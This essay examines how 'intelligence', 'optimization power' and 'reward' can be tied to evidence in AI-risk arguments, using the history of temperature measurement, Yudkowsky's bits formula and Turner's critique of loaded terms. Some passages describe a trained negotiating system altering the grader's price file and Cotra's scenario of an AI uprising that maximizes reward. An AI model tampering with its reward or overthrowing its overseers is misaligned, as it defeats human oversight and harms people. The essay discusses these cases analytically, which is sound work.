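# How "intelligence", "optimization power" and "capability" are tied to evidence in arguments about AI risk

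## What it takes for an abstract term to refer to something observable

Arguments about the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) often depend on a few abstract terms. People who expect advanced AI to be dangerous say that it will have more "intelligence", "capability" or "optimization power" (roughly, the power to bring about outcomes that would otherwise be unlikely) than humans. Critics reply that these terms are too vague to support a forecast. The dispute is partly about AI and partly about measurement, meaning what someone would have to observe to learn whether such a claim is true.

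What would count as evidence for the claim that a more intelligent system will outmanoeuvre us depends on what "intelligent" means. Suppose a company has an AI system negotiate supply contracts with an experienced human buyer. If "intelligent" means scoring high on written tests, the claim predicts that a system with better exam results than the buyer will get the better deal, from the first negotiation on. A top-scoring system that regularly lost would be evidence against it. If "intelligent" means quick to learn, the claim predicts that the system will improve faster than the buyer and overtake them. It may well lose the first ten negotiations, so testing the claim would require a record of many rounds. If "intelligent" means good at getting what one wants, the system wins more or less by definition, because outmanoeuvring people is one way of getting what one wants. No negotiation could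 then refute the claim, but it would still be an open question whether anybody can build such a system, and how anyone would recognise it before it had won.

People who all agree with the sentence may therefore expect quite different things. Three terms from philosophy and the social sciences help keep the readings apart. The *referent* of a word is the observable thing, or class of cases, that the word picks out. An *operationalization* is a rule for which observation or procedure decides whether, or how much, the word applies, such as "count how many of twenty negotiations end above the market price". A *proxy* is a measurable quantity that people use in place of the one they care about. Most tests of AI are proxies. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) notes that people care whether a system can do mathematics because that determines whether it can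 file taxes or price insurance, and that a test score only estimates this.

A *construct* is a property that nobody can observe directly and that researchers infer from test results or other data. Reasoning ability is a construct, and so is socioeconomic status, an example in Jacobs and Wallach's *Measurement and Fairness* (2019). *Construct validity* is the degree to which a test supports the conclusions that people draw from it about a construct. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) lists several kinds of evidence for the construct validity of AI tests, including whether a test looks like a reasonable test of the property, whether it covers all the important parts, and whether its results agree with those of tests of similar properties but not with those of tests of different properties. Desai and Ho (2026) found in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* that tests of differently named AI capabilities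 often rank models about as similarly as tests of the same capability, which makes the last condition hard to meet.

An attempt to measure an abstract term can go wrong in the definition or in the instrument built from it. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, illustrate the steps with text that demeans social groups. The phrase starts as a loose cluster of meanings. Researchers narrow it to an explicit definition by choosing which groups to consider and which signs to look for, such as likening a group to an animal or a disease. They then build an instrument, such as guidelines for annotators who count those signs in an AI system's output. Someone might object that the definition leaves out slurs, or that the annotators miscount. These objections need different remedies, but disputes over whether an AI system "reasons" easily confuse them.

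### How "hot" became a quantity

Temperature was once as vague a term as "intelligence" is now, and people learned to measure it without starting from a definition. The philosopher Hasok Chang describes how they did this in *Inventing Temperature* (2004).

People first judged temperature by how warm things felt, which ranks things roughly and sometimes wrongly. In a familiar demonstration, described in NYU's lecture notes on *Inventing Temperature*, someone holds one hand in hot water and the other in cold, then puts both into the same lukewarm basin. The water feels cool to the first hand and warm to the second. A thermoscope, which has a fluid that visibly expands when heated but no numbered scale, shows that the basin is equally warm throughout. People came to trust the thermoscope over touch, even though touch had given them a reason to trust the instrument. Chang explains that a new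 standard has to agree with the old one well enough, though not everywhere, so people would have rejected a thermoscope that ranked snow as warmer than a candle flame.

To put numbers on temperature, people needed fixed points, events that always happen at the same temperature. Early candidates included the first night frost, melting butter, deep cellars and the hottest water a hand could bear. Boiling water seemed much better, but its temperature also varied. The Genevan natural philosopher Jean-André De Luc spent four weeks shaking a flask of water to remove the dissolved air, and found that the water then reached 112.2°C at ordinary pressure before it boiled. Henry Cavendish recommended putting the thermometer in the steam instead, which worked for a reason nobody knew at the time. A century later, John Aitken showed that steam condenses reliably at the same temperature only because ordinary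 air is full of dust.

Fixed points defined 0 and 100 on the temperature scale but not the values in between. When a mercury thermometer read 50°C, an alcohol thermometer read 44 and a water thermometer 26, according to a table of Chang's in the NYU notes. (Water is also a poor choice because its volume falls and then rises as it warms past 4°C, so one reading can stand for two temperatures, as Mareš (2016) points out in *Do We Know What the Temperature Is?*) To decide which thermometer was right, one has to know how each fluid's volume depends on temperature, and finding that out requires a thermometer one already trusts.

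De Luc tried to break the circle by mixing equal amounts of freezing and boiling water, on the assumption that the mixture must lie exactly halfway between them. On a scale of 80 degrees, where halfway is 40, mercury read 38.6, alcohol 33.7 and water 19.2. Mercury seemed the most accurate, but John Dalton objected that the method assumed a given amount of heat always warms water by the same number of degrees, which nobody yet knew. In the 1840s the French experimentalist Henri Victor Regnault used a less demanding test, which was that thermometers of one type should at least agree with each other. Near 350°C, mercury thermometers made from two kinds of glass differed by 6.5 degrees, while air thermometers filled to different densities stayed within 0.3 degrees. This counted against mercury but did not prove that air expands evenly. William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, then defined temperature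 without reference to any particular fluid. As Granados Mateo (2026) recounts in *How scientists made temperature measurable*, Thomson started from the theory of heat engines, revised the definition in light of James Joule's work on energy, and worked with Joule to connect the abstract scale to real gas thermometers.

Chang calls this pattern epistemic iteration, in which each stage relies on the standards of the previous one and also corrects them. Tal (2013), in *Old and New Problems in Philosophy of Measurement*, describes it as working out at the same time what a quantity is and what counts as measuring it, since neither question can be answered without the other. The process is circular, but this does no harm as long as each round improves the fit between theory and instruments.

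Even if "intelligence" is badly defined, people may still develop a good way to measure it, so vagueness alone does not show that a question about it is meaningless.

Thomson's theory, which finally gave temperature measurement a sound basis, came more than a century after usable thermometers. But temperature was a lucky case, because different thermometers gave nearly the same readings. Tal doubts that well-being questionnaires will converge in the same way, since what they ought to measure depends partly on ethical judgments. *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (Perrier, 2025) lists further obstacles for AI: the attributes to be measured overlap, systems change with training, and competence in one setting may not carry over to another.

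Which comparisons make sense also depends on the type of scale. Water at 60°C is not twice as hot as water at 30°C, because the zero of the Celsius scale is arbitrary, and the Mohs scale of mineral hardness gives only a ranking. Someone who predicts a system "a thousand times more intelligent" than a person needs a scale on which ratios are meaningful, and a ranking of models by test score does not provide one.

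### Words tied to nothing, and words tied to a single test

An abstract word can be used in such a way that no observation bears on it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and AI risk, gives an invented example in *Making Beliefs Pay Rent (in Anticipated Experiences)* (2007). A professor teaches that a certain novelist is "retropositional", which shows in the novels' "alienated resublimation", which is typical of retropositional writers. Students can repeat this in an exam without knowing what to expect when they open one of the books. Yudkowsky's real example is phlogiston, a substance that alchemists used to explain every fire after it happened, though they could predict nothing with it beforehand. "Intelligence" has the same problem if somebody credits it with each success of an AI system and attributes each failure to a lack of "real" intelligence, without ever saying in advance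 which to expect.

The remedy is to ask what a belief predicts and, better still, what it rules out. The reasoning can include abstract terms that don't describe an experience, as long as it leads to an observation somewhere. For example, we can use the strength of gravity, which is not visible, to predict that we will hear a bowling ball dropped from a 120-metre building crash into the ground about five seconds later. In a 2008 debate on AI, the economist Robin Hanson also asked that the abstractions had already worked in other cases.

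The opposite failure is to tie a word so tightly to one test that the test replaces the idea. The physicist Percy Bridgman came close to recommending this. He had produced pressures nearly 100 times higher than anyone before him, and every known gauge broke down at those pressures, so he had good reason to wonder what "pressure" meant where nobody could measure it. He wrote in 1927 that "we mean by any concept nothing more than a set of operations". On this view, called operationalism, length measured by ruler and length measured by light signal are strictly two concepts. They may share a name for convenience as long as the results agree wherever both methods work.

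The standard objection to operationalism is that if a method of measurement defines a concept, the method is automatically valid, and no one can ask whether it measures the concept well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009) credits this objection to Donald Gillies. Carl Hempel also objected that science would break up into endless separate concepts of length and temperature. Bridgman later conceded that the formula equating a concept with its method of measurement, taken out of context, went too far.

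I think the objection is decisive against the strict doctrine, and AI supplies an easy illustration.

If "reasoning" meant a score on one benchmark (a standard set of test questions), a developer could improve a model's reasoning by training it on the answers. Hardly anyone would accept that, which shows that the word means more than the score. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) relies on this broader meaning. Models with strong results on established reasoning benchmarks had difficulty with tasks in invented languages, and the paper concludes that some of the benchmarks probably lacked construct validity (they did not measure what they were meant to measure). A strict operationalist, who defines a term by the test used to measure it, could only have concluded that the two tests measure different things.

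In 1955 the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl proposed that a construct gets its meaning from a network of expected relations to other constructs and to observations, so that a test is valid if its results fit the network. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, compares this with two later accounts. Samuel Messick and Michael Kane ask whether the evidence justifies a particular interpretation and use of a score. Denny Borsboom requires that the property exist and cause the score. Freiesleben prefers the network account for language models (AI systems that learn from text), because it is unclear what it would mean for a model to possess reasoning as an inner attribute. But the best-developed network describes people, in whom reasoning goes together with working memory and other abilities. Someone who hears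 that a model "reasons well" is likely to assume that the same abilities go together in the model, which would have to be tested.

Despite the objection, Bridgman's caution holds in one respect, because measures can fail when people use them in new conditions without checking them. Johann Gmelin, travelling in Siberia between 1733 and 1743, recorded a temperature of −120°F and trusted the thermometer over his senses, but the mercury had frozen, as the NYU notes explain. The English potter Josiah Wedgwood measured the heat of kilns by how much clay shrank, and his figure for an air-furnace converted to 21,877°F. No ordinary thermometer worked at such heat, yet the chemist John Frederic Daniell could still tell that Wedgwood's figures were wrong. They put the melting point of silver at four and a half times red heat, and anyone who had ruined a silver crucible knew that silver melts soon after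 it glows bright red. Chemists could catch a bad instrument because "temperature" was also tied to what they knew of fuel, furnaces and melting metal, whereas a term tied to only one measure can't be checked this way.

### Techniques for connecting words to evidence

One of several ways to find those ties is to stop using the disputed word. In *Taboo Your Words* (2008), Yudkowsky imagines two people who disagree over whether a tree falling in a deserted forest makes a sound. If they can't use the word "sound", one says that the tree causes acoustic vibrations, the other says that it causes no auditory experience, and they no longer disagree. Avoiding a word can also expose a hidden disagreement. Yudkowsky guesses that at least half of a group of futurists would say yes if asked whether they expect "Artificial Intelligence" within thirty years, and that their agreement might disappear once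 they had to describe what they expected to see. He advises describing outward observations and inner mechanisms rather than replacing the old label with a new one.

The technique has a limit, because a person who cannot replace a word may still be talking about something real. In 1650 nobody could have described heat satisfactorily without using the word or a synonym, yet there was plenty to discover about it. Failure to define a term is a reason to look for its ties to observation rather than dismiss the subject.

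Another habit is to test every step of an argument against the same concrete example, such as the contract negotiation. This catches words that change meaning between premise and conclusion. Comparisons with known minds, such as those of chimpanzees or famous scientists, work much like the early fixed points. They give a word rough positions on a scale before anyone has defined it, with the same risk that the points are less fixed than they look.

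People can also fix a threshold in advance. *Elements of Rationalist Discourse* (2023), a set of norms for productive argument, asks readers to reward predictions registered beforehand. For example, someone could crudely operationalize "outmanoeuvre" as "the system will get better terms than the buyer in fifteen of twenty negotiations". If they write that down before the negotiations start, they can't change the threshold afterwards without others being able to notice.

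Three questions apply to any attempt to connect "intelligence" or a related term to evidence. The first is what the term is tied to. The answer should be specific enough that two people who disagree about AI could apply it and get the same result. The second is what result would change the claim. If no score, contest or experiment would lead its supporters to weaken it or its critics to accept it, the measurement isn't evidence for or against it. The third is whether the risk argument uses the term in the same sense as the measurement. An exam can accurately test what an AI system knows without showing whether the system could talk an experienced buyer into a ruinous contract.

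## Optimization power measured in bits

"Optimization power" is the only abstract term in arguments about AI risk that comes with a formula. Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed it in two 2008 blog posts, *Optimization* and *Measuring Optimization Power*, expecting readers to ask what "intelligence" meant.

The formula is based on the idea that a capable agent can achieve outcomes that make up only a small fraction of what is possible. A Toyota Corolla consists of roughly 10^29 atoms, and almost no other arrangement of them would be a vehicle, let alone one that a driver would like as much. Far better cars are possible, but the designers still had to find an arrangement within the tiny fraction that are at least as good as the Corolla.

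To calculate how tiny, one needs a *preference ordering*, which ranks the possible outcomes from best to worst as the optimizer sees them, and a *measure*, which gives each outcome a weight. (With a finite number of outcomes, one can simply count them.) Add up the weight of every outcome that ranks at least as high as the one that occurred, and divide by the weight of all outcomes. This gives the chance that a random pick would have turned out as well or better. Then take the negative base-2 logarithm:

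optimization power in bits = −log₂ (share of outcomes at least as good as the one achieved)

Each extra bit halves the target, so 20 bits correspond to about one chance in a million.

Suppose someone lays out ten numbered cards in perfect order. Only one of the 3,628,800 possible arrangements is perfect, so this person has exerted 21.8 bits of optimization power. If we would have accepted any of the best 100 arrangements, the target would be one in 36,288 arrangements, or 15.1 bits.

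Yudkowsky did not equate intelligence with this number, but defined it as "efficient cross-domain optimization". "Efficient" means that resources count. Evolution produced the butterfly, which no engineer can yet build, but it needed billions of years and millions of species, so Yudkowsky calls it stupid by human standards. "Cross-domain" excludes specialists such as Deep Blue, the computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess and could do nothing else. A bee builds hives and a beaver builds dams, while a human can watch both and build a dam with a honeycomb structure. Yudkowsky gave a formula only for the bits, not for efficiency or breadth. (Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter had already proposed a formal definition that covers many environments at once.)

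### What would have happened otherwise

Counting all 3,628,800 arrangements equally assumes that the cards would otherwise have arrived in random order. If they instead come from a machine that leaves them either sorted or with one pair swapped, there are only 46 possible arrangements, the sorted one and one for each of the 45 pairs. If these are equally likely, perfect order scores only 5.5 bits. If we rank arrangements by how many swaps would sort them, a row with one pair swapped scores 16.3 bits against a random shuffle but zero against the machine, which always does at least that well.

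The score therefore depends on the baseline distribution, which gives the probability of each outcome when no optimizer acts. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), a later attempt to make the idea more rigorous, defines the number of bits as the negative logarithm of the baseline probability of an outcome at least as good as the one achieved.

Anyone can find the baseline for the cards by watching what the machine does when left alone, but the baseline is much harder to find for most things that people care about. A commenter on the 2023 post called the choice of a default distribution "the entire problem" and pointed out that getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert, so the two places need different baselines. But to say how different, we would already have to know how hard it is to get a taco in each place, which is close to what we were trying to measure.

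Different baselines also explain a common disagreement about AI. Yudkowsky noticed that people give no credit for solutions that seem obvious to them, no matter how hard a chimpanzee or a snail would find them. They measure from what a person can do without effort rather than from random noise, so they can watch a program improve enormously and still say, as many people did in 2008, that machines aren't intelligent at all. Neither baseline is wrong, but the claim that one system has more optimization power than another is incomplete unless the baseline is specified.

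### Goals inferred from behaviour

Applying the formula also requires knowing the optimizer's preferences, and often the only evidence for these is the behaviour they are meant to explain. The economist Robin Hanson raised this problem in the first comment on *Optimization*, writing that unless we limit which preferences are plausible, "we might explain any behavior as the optimization of some preferences." For example, if someone deals ten cards at random and gets 7, 2, 9, 4 and so on, we could declare that they wanted exactly that sequence, and by the formula they would have exerted 21.8 bits of optimization power.

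Yudkowsky answered that a goal is worth assuming only if it shortens our description of what happens. To say that the dealer wanted that particular arrangement, we have to specify the arrangement, which takes 21.8 bits. We then save 21.8 bits when we describe what the dealer did, so we gain nothing. But if the cards come out in the same order after each of ten thorough shuffles, we state the goal once and save 21.8 bits ten times, for a net gain of about 196 bits. The goal is then worth assuming even if the order looks meaningless to us.

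The answer works well for anything whose goals stay the same for longer than it takes to observe them. It doesn't help much with an event that happens only once. It also fails when preferences are circular, as when gene variant A displaces B, B displaces C and C displaces A, because then there is no ranking to count from.

Assuming a goal must also be more useful than a plain mechanical description. If a coin always lands heads, we can predict the result without assuming that the coin has a goal. Assuming a goal is useful for Deep Blue because its opponents could predict its victory much more easily than its moves. An observer who could compute every move in advance would not need the goal, so whether something counts as an optimizer depends partly on what the observer can compute.

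### Effort, resources and the size of the problem

Tim Tyler, another commenter on the first post, objected that if we leave out the number of attempts, the time and the resources, the best method is usually exhaustive search. For example, someone who can't sort the cards could keep shuffling them until they happened to fall in order. This would take about 3.6 million shuffles on average, or more than a year at one shuffle every ten seconds, but would score the same 21.8 bits as sorting the cards by hand in ten seconds.

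Yudkowsky suggested dividing the bits by the resources used. This distinguishes the two people but doesn't give a stable figure for either. The shuffler needs about 36,000 shuffles to reach one of the best 100 arrangements and 100 times as many to reach perfect order. Since the first result counts as 15.1 bits and the second as 21.8, the same method looks about 70 times less efficient on the harder task.

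Hanson objected that dividing by total resources made little sense. An economist would use a production function, which relates output to each of several inputs, and would still have trouble deciding which inputs count as intelligence. Yudkowsky soon admitted that the division was "handwaving". It might only be possible to say that one mind does better than another with the same resources, and some pairs of minds might not allow even that comparison.

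The score also grows with the size of the problem. One commenter compared two tasks that each require writing ten million binary digits. In the first, all the digits must be the same. Only two strings qualify, so success is worth 9,999,999 bits, although a few lines of code are enough. In the second, the digits must play as a pleasant song when read as an MP3 file. Many more strings qualify, so the score is lower, but most people would think the song took more intelligence. Yudkowsky replied that the first task is harder for someone who guesses blindly, and looks trivial to us only because we immediately see the short program. The reply is consistent, but it means the score can depend more on the problem than on the ability of whoever solved it.

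### Wealth and power

Hanson also asked how optimization power differs from wealth and power, which likewise let people achieve unlikely goals. A rich person who can't sort cards can pay someone who can, and the formula gives the result the same score whoever sorted the cards. Yudkowsky agreed that raw bits in one domain are not intelligence, and said the difference was efficiency and breadth. Measuring efficiency would then mean dividing the bits by the resources used, including money, but nobody has a good way to do that.

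How much the objection matters depends on the argument. Yudkowsky was concerned with what an AI could do to the world, and wrote that if a machine wipes out humanity, it makes no difference whether someone thinks it was "not really intelligent". It makes sense to count a system's money, access and helpers along with its intelligence when estimating how much harm it could do.

Another common argument starts with a system that is very good at, say, science or programming, and concludes that it would gain more control over the world than people have. The objection is serious here. If "intelligent" means able to achieve unlikely goals by any means, including wealth, then an intelligent system is powerful by definition. Whether skill at science or programming would bring it power is still an open question, and measuring optimization power in bits can't settle it because the measure doesn't separate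 skill from power.

### When a high score is not evidence of an optimizer

Yudkowsky also wrote that highly optimized events are strong evidence for optimization processes that produce them. A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* replied that this repeats a familiar mistake about p-values, which give the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there is no real effect. The number of bits depends on the combined probability of the actual outcome and all better ones, while the strength of the evidence depends on how likely the actual outcome is with an optimizer compared with without one. If we know that any optimizer present would exert at least 100 bits, an outcome worth 10 bits is evidence against there being one, even though only one random outcome in 1,024 would be at least as good.

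The card example shows that the commenter is right. If either a machine shuffled the row or a person who never makes mistakes sorted it, one swapped pair proves that the machine shuffled it, even though the row scores 16.3 bits. If we also allow for careless people, the same row becomes strong evidence that one of them sorted it. To use the score as evidence, we need to know roughly how strong the possible optimizers are. The commenter noted that the problem goes away if every strength is equally likely, but that assumption needs defending.

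### An ideal standard

Yudkowsky conceded that nobody can calculate the bits exactly for the vast majority of real-world problems. He defended the measure as a "gold standard", a simple idea that more practical methods are meant to approximate. He compared it to Bayesian updating, the rule for revising probabilities based on evidence, which people also can't carry out exactly. Two days later he wrote that he had more or less given up on an operational test in his definition, because a fixed test, such as a chess match, would exclude creative shortcuts like plucking the opponent's queen off the board.

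The history of temperature suggests that this defence lacks a connection between the ideal and actual measurements. Absolute temperature was also an ideal, but Thomson and Joule connected it to real gas thermometers. Optimization power has such a connection for cards, board games and other small formal problems. But two people who applied the formula to an election campaign with different baselines could get results thousands of bits apart, and they would have no instrument to check which was closer.

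The idea has at least one observable consequence. An observer judging a plan before anyone carries it out has to rely on their own beliefs about where it will lead, and so will underrate a planner who understands the world better. According to Yudkowsky, the main sign of this is that the planner's results are consistently better, on average, than the observer expected. A buyer negotiating with an AI system could check for this by writing down the price they expect before each round.

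### Bottle caps, livers and balls in valleys

One might ask whether a system optimizes at all before asking how much. The AI researcher Daniel Filan challenged definitions under which a system optimizes for a goal if the goal is achieved better with the system in place than with it absent or scrambled. Such definitions would count a bottle cap as an optimizer because it keeps water in a bottle. If each of 1,000 water molecules would otherwise have an even chance of being outside, a cap that keeps them all in scores 1,000 bits, far more than anyone can score with ten cards.

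Yudkowsky could reply that "rigid lid" is a simpler description than "optimizer". Filan's second example, the liver, is harder to dismiss this way. A liver is complicated, and a person could not earn money without one, but it seems absurd to say that the liver is optimizing its owner's bank balance.

In *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*, Filan added the opposite case, an optimizer that fails the test. The title refers to the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who imagined people who choose an action themselves, unaware that something would have made them do it anyway. In a version with cards, one person sorts them while another stands ready to take over. The cards would end up in order even without the first person, who therefore scores zero bits despite having done all the sorting.

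Alex Flint avoids these cases in *The ground of optimization* (2020) by considering the whole system, such as the cards together with the person, instead of looking for an optimizer inside it. Flint defines an *optimizing system* as one that tends to move from any of a broad set of starting states (the basin of attraction) towards a much smaller set of target states, and continues to do so when something disturbs it.

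One example of an optimizing system is a computer program that finds the square root of two by improving an estimate step by step. If we overwrite the estimate while the program is running, it still arrives at the same answer. A team of builders will likewise replace a wall that somebody removes overnight. Billiard balls in motion are not an optimizing system, because if we nudge one of them, they come to rest somewhere else.

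The bottle cap fails Flint's test because the water starts inside and stays there, and a molecule placed outside has no tendency to return. Flint compares Filan's question about the liver to asking whether the planet or the star does the orbiting. The person and the surrounding economy form an optimizing system, and the liver is a necessary part of it.

Unlike the measure in bits, this definition suggests an experiment. If we swap two cards while someone is sorting them, that person will correct the swap, but if the cards merely arrived sorted, they will stay swapped. Robustness is also close to what worries people about advanced AI, that a system might still reach its goal after they have tried to stop it.

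But the definition covers much more than dangerous machines. A ball rolling to the bottom of a valley is a weak optimizing system, and a tree is a very robust one. Flint accepts this and treats optimization as a matter of degree. Adding a robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom lets the system cope with more disturbances, because the robot can lift the ball over a barrier. The system also becomes fragile in new ways, since changing a single bit of the robot's code might stop it or reverse its goal. Flint describes robustness by how many kinds of disturbance a system can withstand and how large they can be, and does not combine these into one figure.

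*Defining optimization*, an undated page from a research group's wiki, states that there is no accepted formal definition of an optimizing system and that people tend to feel they "know it when they see it".

### Attempts to count how much better

Yudkowsky's formula uses only the ranking of outcomes. If three outcomes are equally likely, the second-best scores 0.6 bits whether it is almost as good as the best or barely better than the worst. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* looked for a measure that would reflect this difference by using utilities, numbers for how much an agent values each outcome. It followed the example of Claude Shannon's theory of communication, which turned "information" from a vague word into a quantity that engineers can measure in bits in any medium.

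However, utilities have no natural zero or unit. Two different sets of numbers can describe the same preferences, just as Celsius and Fahrenheit can describe the same temperature, and a good measure should give the same result for both. One candidate measures every utility from the worst outcome under consideration, then calculates what fraction of the baseline's expected utility above that floor comes from outcomes at least as good as the one achieved. The score no longer depends on the choice of zero or unit, but it now depends on the floor, so adding a terrible outcome could change it even if that outcome has no chance of happening.

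Another candidate measure builds on work by the AI researcher John Wentworth, who showed how to translate utilities into probabilities. Under this translation, an agent that maximizes expected utility also minimizes the number of bits needed to describe the outcome. The equivalence is exact, but the bits gained are just the utility gained in different units, so doubling all the utilities doubles the score without changing the agent's preferences.

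Three months later, in *Optimisation Measures*, mattmacdermott and Gietelink Oldenziel (2023) formally stated the conditions they wanted a measure of optimization to meet and showed that no measure can meet them all. They took this as negative evidence about the whole search for a counterpart to Shannon's theory. They also presented a proposal by Scott Garrabrant that relaxes one of the conditions. One could still argue that a condition is unnecessary, but which one to drop depends on what the measure is for, so there may be no single measure of optimization that suits every purpose.

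### A thermodynamic score for GPT-5 and expert writers

*Thermodynamic Measure of Intelligence* (Chattopadhyay, 2026) also bases its measure on improbability, and reports scores for human writers and for GPT-5, a language model that OpenAI released in 2025. The measure uses "rare-valid" outcomes, which are very unlikely under a passive baseline but meet some standard of validity, such as being a coherent sentence or a working program. If the baseline produces these outcomes with probability δ and the system produces them with probability P, the score is (P − δ)/δ.

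A perfect card sorter raises the probability of perfect order from 1 in 3,628,800 to 1, so it scores 3,628,799. If we add one and take the base-2 logarithm, we get 21.8 bits again. In this simple case the new score is Yudkowsky's number in another form, with a standard of validity replacing the optimizer's preferences. Chattopadhyay accepts that someone has to choose the standard and the baseline, and thinks these choices are what make the measurement meaningful.

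The paper's central theorem is that a system can score high only if it has an internal model that accurately identifies the rare-valid outcomes. The proof assumes that the system does not raise the probability of valid outcomes that its model does not identify. This assumption already contains most of the conclusion. Natural selection also seems to violate the assumption, since it produced butterflies without any model of them.

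To score writers, Chattopadhyay started from an estimate that English has about 5 × 10^21 interpretable sentences of 3 to 20 words. His target was exemplary sentences, and he estimated that there are ten million of them by assuming 2,000 great works with 5,000 sentences each. If all interpretable sentences are equally likely under the baseline, the probability that a random one is exemplary is 2 × 10^−15. He assumed, without measuring it, that an expert writer's probability of writing an exemplary sentence is about 1, which gives expert writers a score of 5 × 10^14.

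GPT-5's score depends on one more measurement, the average unpredictability of its text per character. The average was 0.74 bits in 197 long texts by GPT-5 and 0.77 bits in 4,341 texts from Project Gutenberg, an online library of mostly older books. Over a 100-character sentence, the 0.03-bit gap adds up to 3 bits, a factor of eight. Chattopadhyay therefore took GPT-5 to be one-eighth as likely as an expert to write an exemplary sentence, which gave it a score of 6.25 × 10^13.

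With so many texts, the small difference between the averages is probably real, but it doesn't measure quality. GPT-5's texts had a standard deviation of 0.08. By the same calculation, a model that averaged 0.82 bits, one standard deviation higher, would be 32 times as likely as an expert to write an exemplary sentence. That is impossible if the expert's probability is already about 1. Randomly typed letters would score higher still. Chattopadhyay acknowledges that unpredictability is only a proxy here and that unpredictable text may be incoherent. But nobody judged GPT-5's sentences to produce these scores, so the factor of eight doesn't show whether GPT-5 or an expert writes better.

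The highest score in the paper goes to a version of Maxwell's demon, an imaginary being that sorts fast gas molecules from slow ones. For a cubic millimetre of air, the demon's score is at least 1 followed by 450 trillion zeros, while the expert writer's has 15 digits. As with the ten million identical digits, the score is high because one simple rule is applied an enormous number of times, and each molecule the demon sorts makes the result more improbable.

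## Whether talk of reward, optimizers and wanting misleads

Most arguments about AI risk use ordinary prose rather than formulas. They include technical terms, such as "reward" and "optimizer", that also have everyday meanings, so a reader may take a term in its everyday sense and draw a conclusion that nobody has argued for.

In the 1970s, some AI researchers gave parts of their programs names such as UNDERSTAND or GOAL. Drew McDermott (1976), in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, objected that such names mislead people, above all the person who wrote the program. Naming a routine after its purpose is good practice if the programmer knows how to achieve it, as with a routine called SORT. But nobody knew how to make a program understand anything, so a programmer who called the main loop UNDERSTAND was assuming what they had to show. McDermott advised calling the loop G0034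 and trying to convince somebody that G0034 implements some part of understanding. The programmer could also choose a name that describes what the loop does, such as NODE-NET-INTERSECTION-FINDER. According to a summary by Jocelyn Ireson-Paine, McDermott admitted to making the same kind of mistake.

A program can also pass this test. If G0034 reliably answered questions about unfamiliar stories, people would start to say that it understood the stories, even though its name gives no hint of that.

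In *Dreams of AI alignment*, the AI researcher Alex Turner (2024) directed McDermott's complaint about misleading names at people who study AI risk, Turner included. Turner thought that such names made AI look too dangerous, whereas McDermott's concern had been that they made programs look too clever. Turner wrote that much of the case for accident risk, the risk that AI does serious harm its developers never intended, amounts to "a set of subtle word games". The essay lists about twenty suspect terms, including "reward", "optimal", "agent", "power-seeking" and even "learning".

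### "Reward" and "optimize"

Suppose a company uses reinforcement learning to train an AI system to negotiate supply contracts. The system goes through thousands of practice negotiations, and a grading program gives each one a number, which engineers call the reward, based on the price. A training algorithm then adjusts the system to make whatever it did in the high-reward negotiations more likely.

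In everyday life, a reward is something that people like and work to get. So when engineers say "We rewarded the system for low prices", they seem to be saying that the system wants rewards, though they have only described how the algorithm changed it. Turner thinks that training uses reward to optimize the AI, but that the AI probably won't try to maximize reward.

A system that gets low prices after this training may just have learned useful habits, such as opening with a low offer and then waiting. It may instead be aiming at low prices, or at high scores. We could find out more by giving it access to the file where the grader looks up the price, because only a system that aims at high scores would have a reason to change the number in the file.

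The word "optimize" can hide a similar inference. Training optimizes a system in the sense that an algorithm changes it little by little to improve a score. It doesn't follow that the trained system is itself an optimizer, meaning something that searches for ways to reach a goal. An algorithm can optimize the shape of a chair, for example, but the chair doesn't search for anything. Measuring optimization in bits can't show whether a system is an optimizer, because the measure scores the outcome and not the process that led to it. One commenter on Turner's essay would like people to avoid the word and say which feedback loop changes which quantity, whether the loop has the same effect each time, and what else it affects.

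Another commenter noted that "maximize" is ambiguous too, since it can mean making a quantity as large as possible or only trying to make it large. People who say they are maximizing their income usually mean the second, and they still take holidays.

### Whether the arguments depend on the words

Many who replied to Turner accepted that the terms are suggestive. Ryan Greenblatt, who researches how to control untrustworthy AI systems, agreed but thought this was little evidence about whether the case for AI risk depends on the terms. People can use a misleading word in an argument that would work just as well without it. Turner answered that the essay was not meant to support the remark about word games, which was a separate belief.

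Turner and Greenblatt then discussed a 2022 argument by the researcher Ajeya Cotra. She described an AI that developers train by rewarding good performance, and argued that once such an AI was powerful enough, an uprising could be the action that maximized its reward. Turner thought that without the word "reward" it would be harder to justify singling out particular long-term goals for the AI. Greenblatt replied that the argument would stand if Cotra had instead written "thing that resulted in reinforcement".

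The substitution gives each of them part of what they wanted. The argument still makes sense, so it doesn't depend on a play on words. But it now explicitly states the premise that an AI will pursue whatever led to reinforcement in its training, and in this wording the premise no longer sounds true by definition. Greenblatt's own doubts about Cotra's scenario were about monitoring rather than vocabulary. Developers could train a second copy of the model to recognize bad actions from human-labelled examples, and this monitor might well catch the dangerous ones.

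Another commenter proposed criticizing faulty arguments rather than word choice. This commenter uses "expectation" to mean a probability-weighted average, not the anticipation of some inner consciousness, and didn't want to have to prove it every time. If somebody uses a loaded term to reach a wrong conclusion, a critic can replace the term with a neutral description and show where the reasoning fails. Until then, in the commenter's view, the critic should assume that the speaker is not confused.

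Turner replied that events had happened in much that order. The bad terms came first, then conversations with the people who used them, in which Turner found mistakes that matched the terms' connotations. Turner also estimated having lost about 3,000 hours to such confusions, and thought new researchers were especially at risk. Judging only the arguments is also hard work. One commenter described keeping in mind both the meaning the speaker probably intends and the one the listener would intend, and admitted to being unable to do this when tired.

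Another objection was that vague wording sometimes accurately reflects how little we know. Turner had suggested replacing "optimal" with the series of actions that has the highest expected utility, judged by the beliefs we ascribe to some entity. A commenter asked how we would know that an AI has beliefs, or that a utility function (a numerical score for each outcome) is the right way to describe its goals. Turner's longer phrase sounds precise but assumes both. Similarly, one could replace the question of whether a system is an agent with the question of whether reinforcement learning produced it, which is easy to answer but isn't what people wanted to know.

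This objection seems right about definitions, but it doesn't justify treating a vague term as settled. Someone who admits they can't yet define "agent" can't also rely on agents having certain properties.

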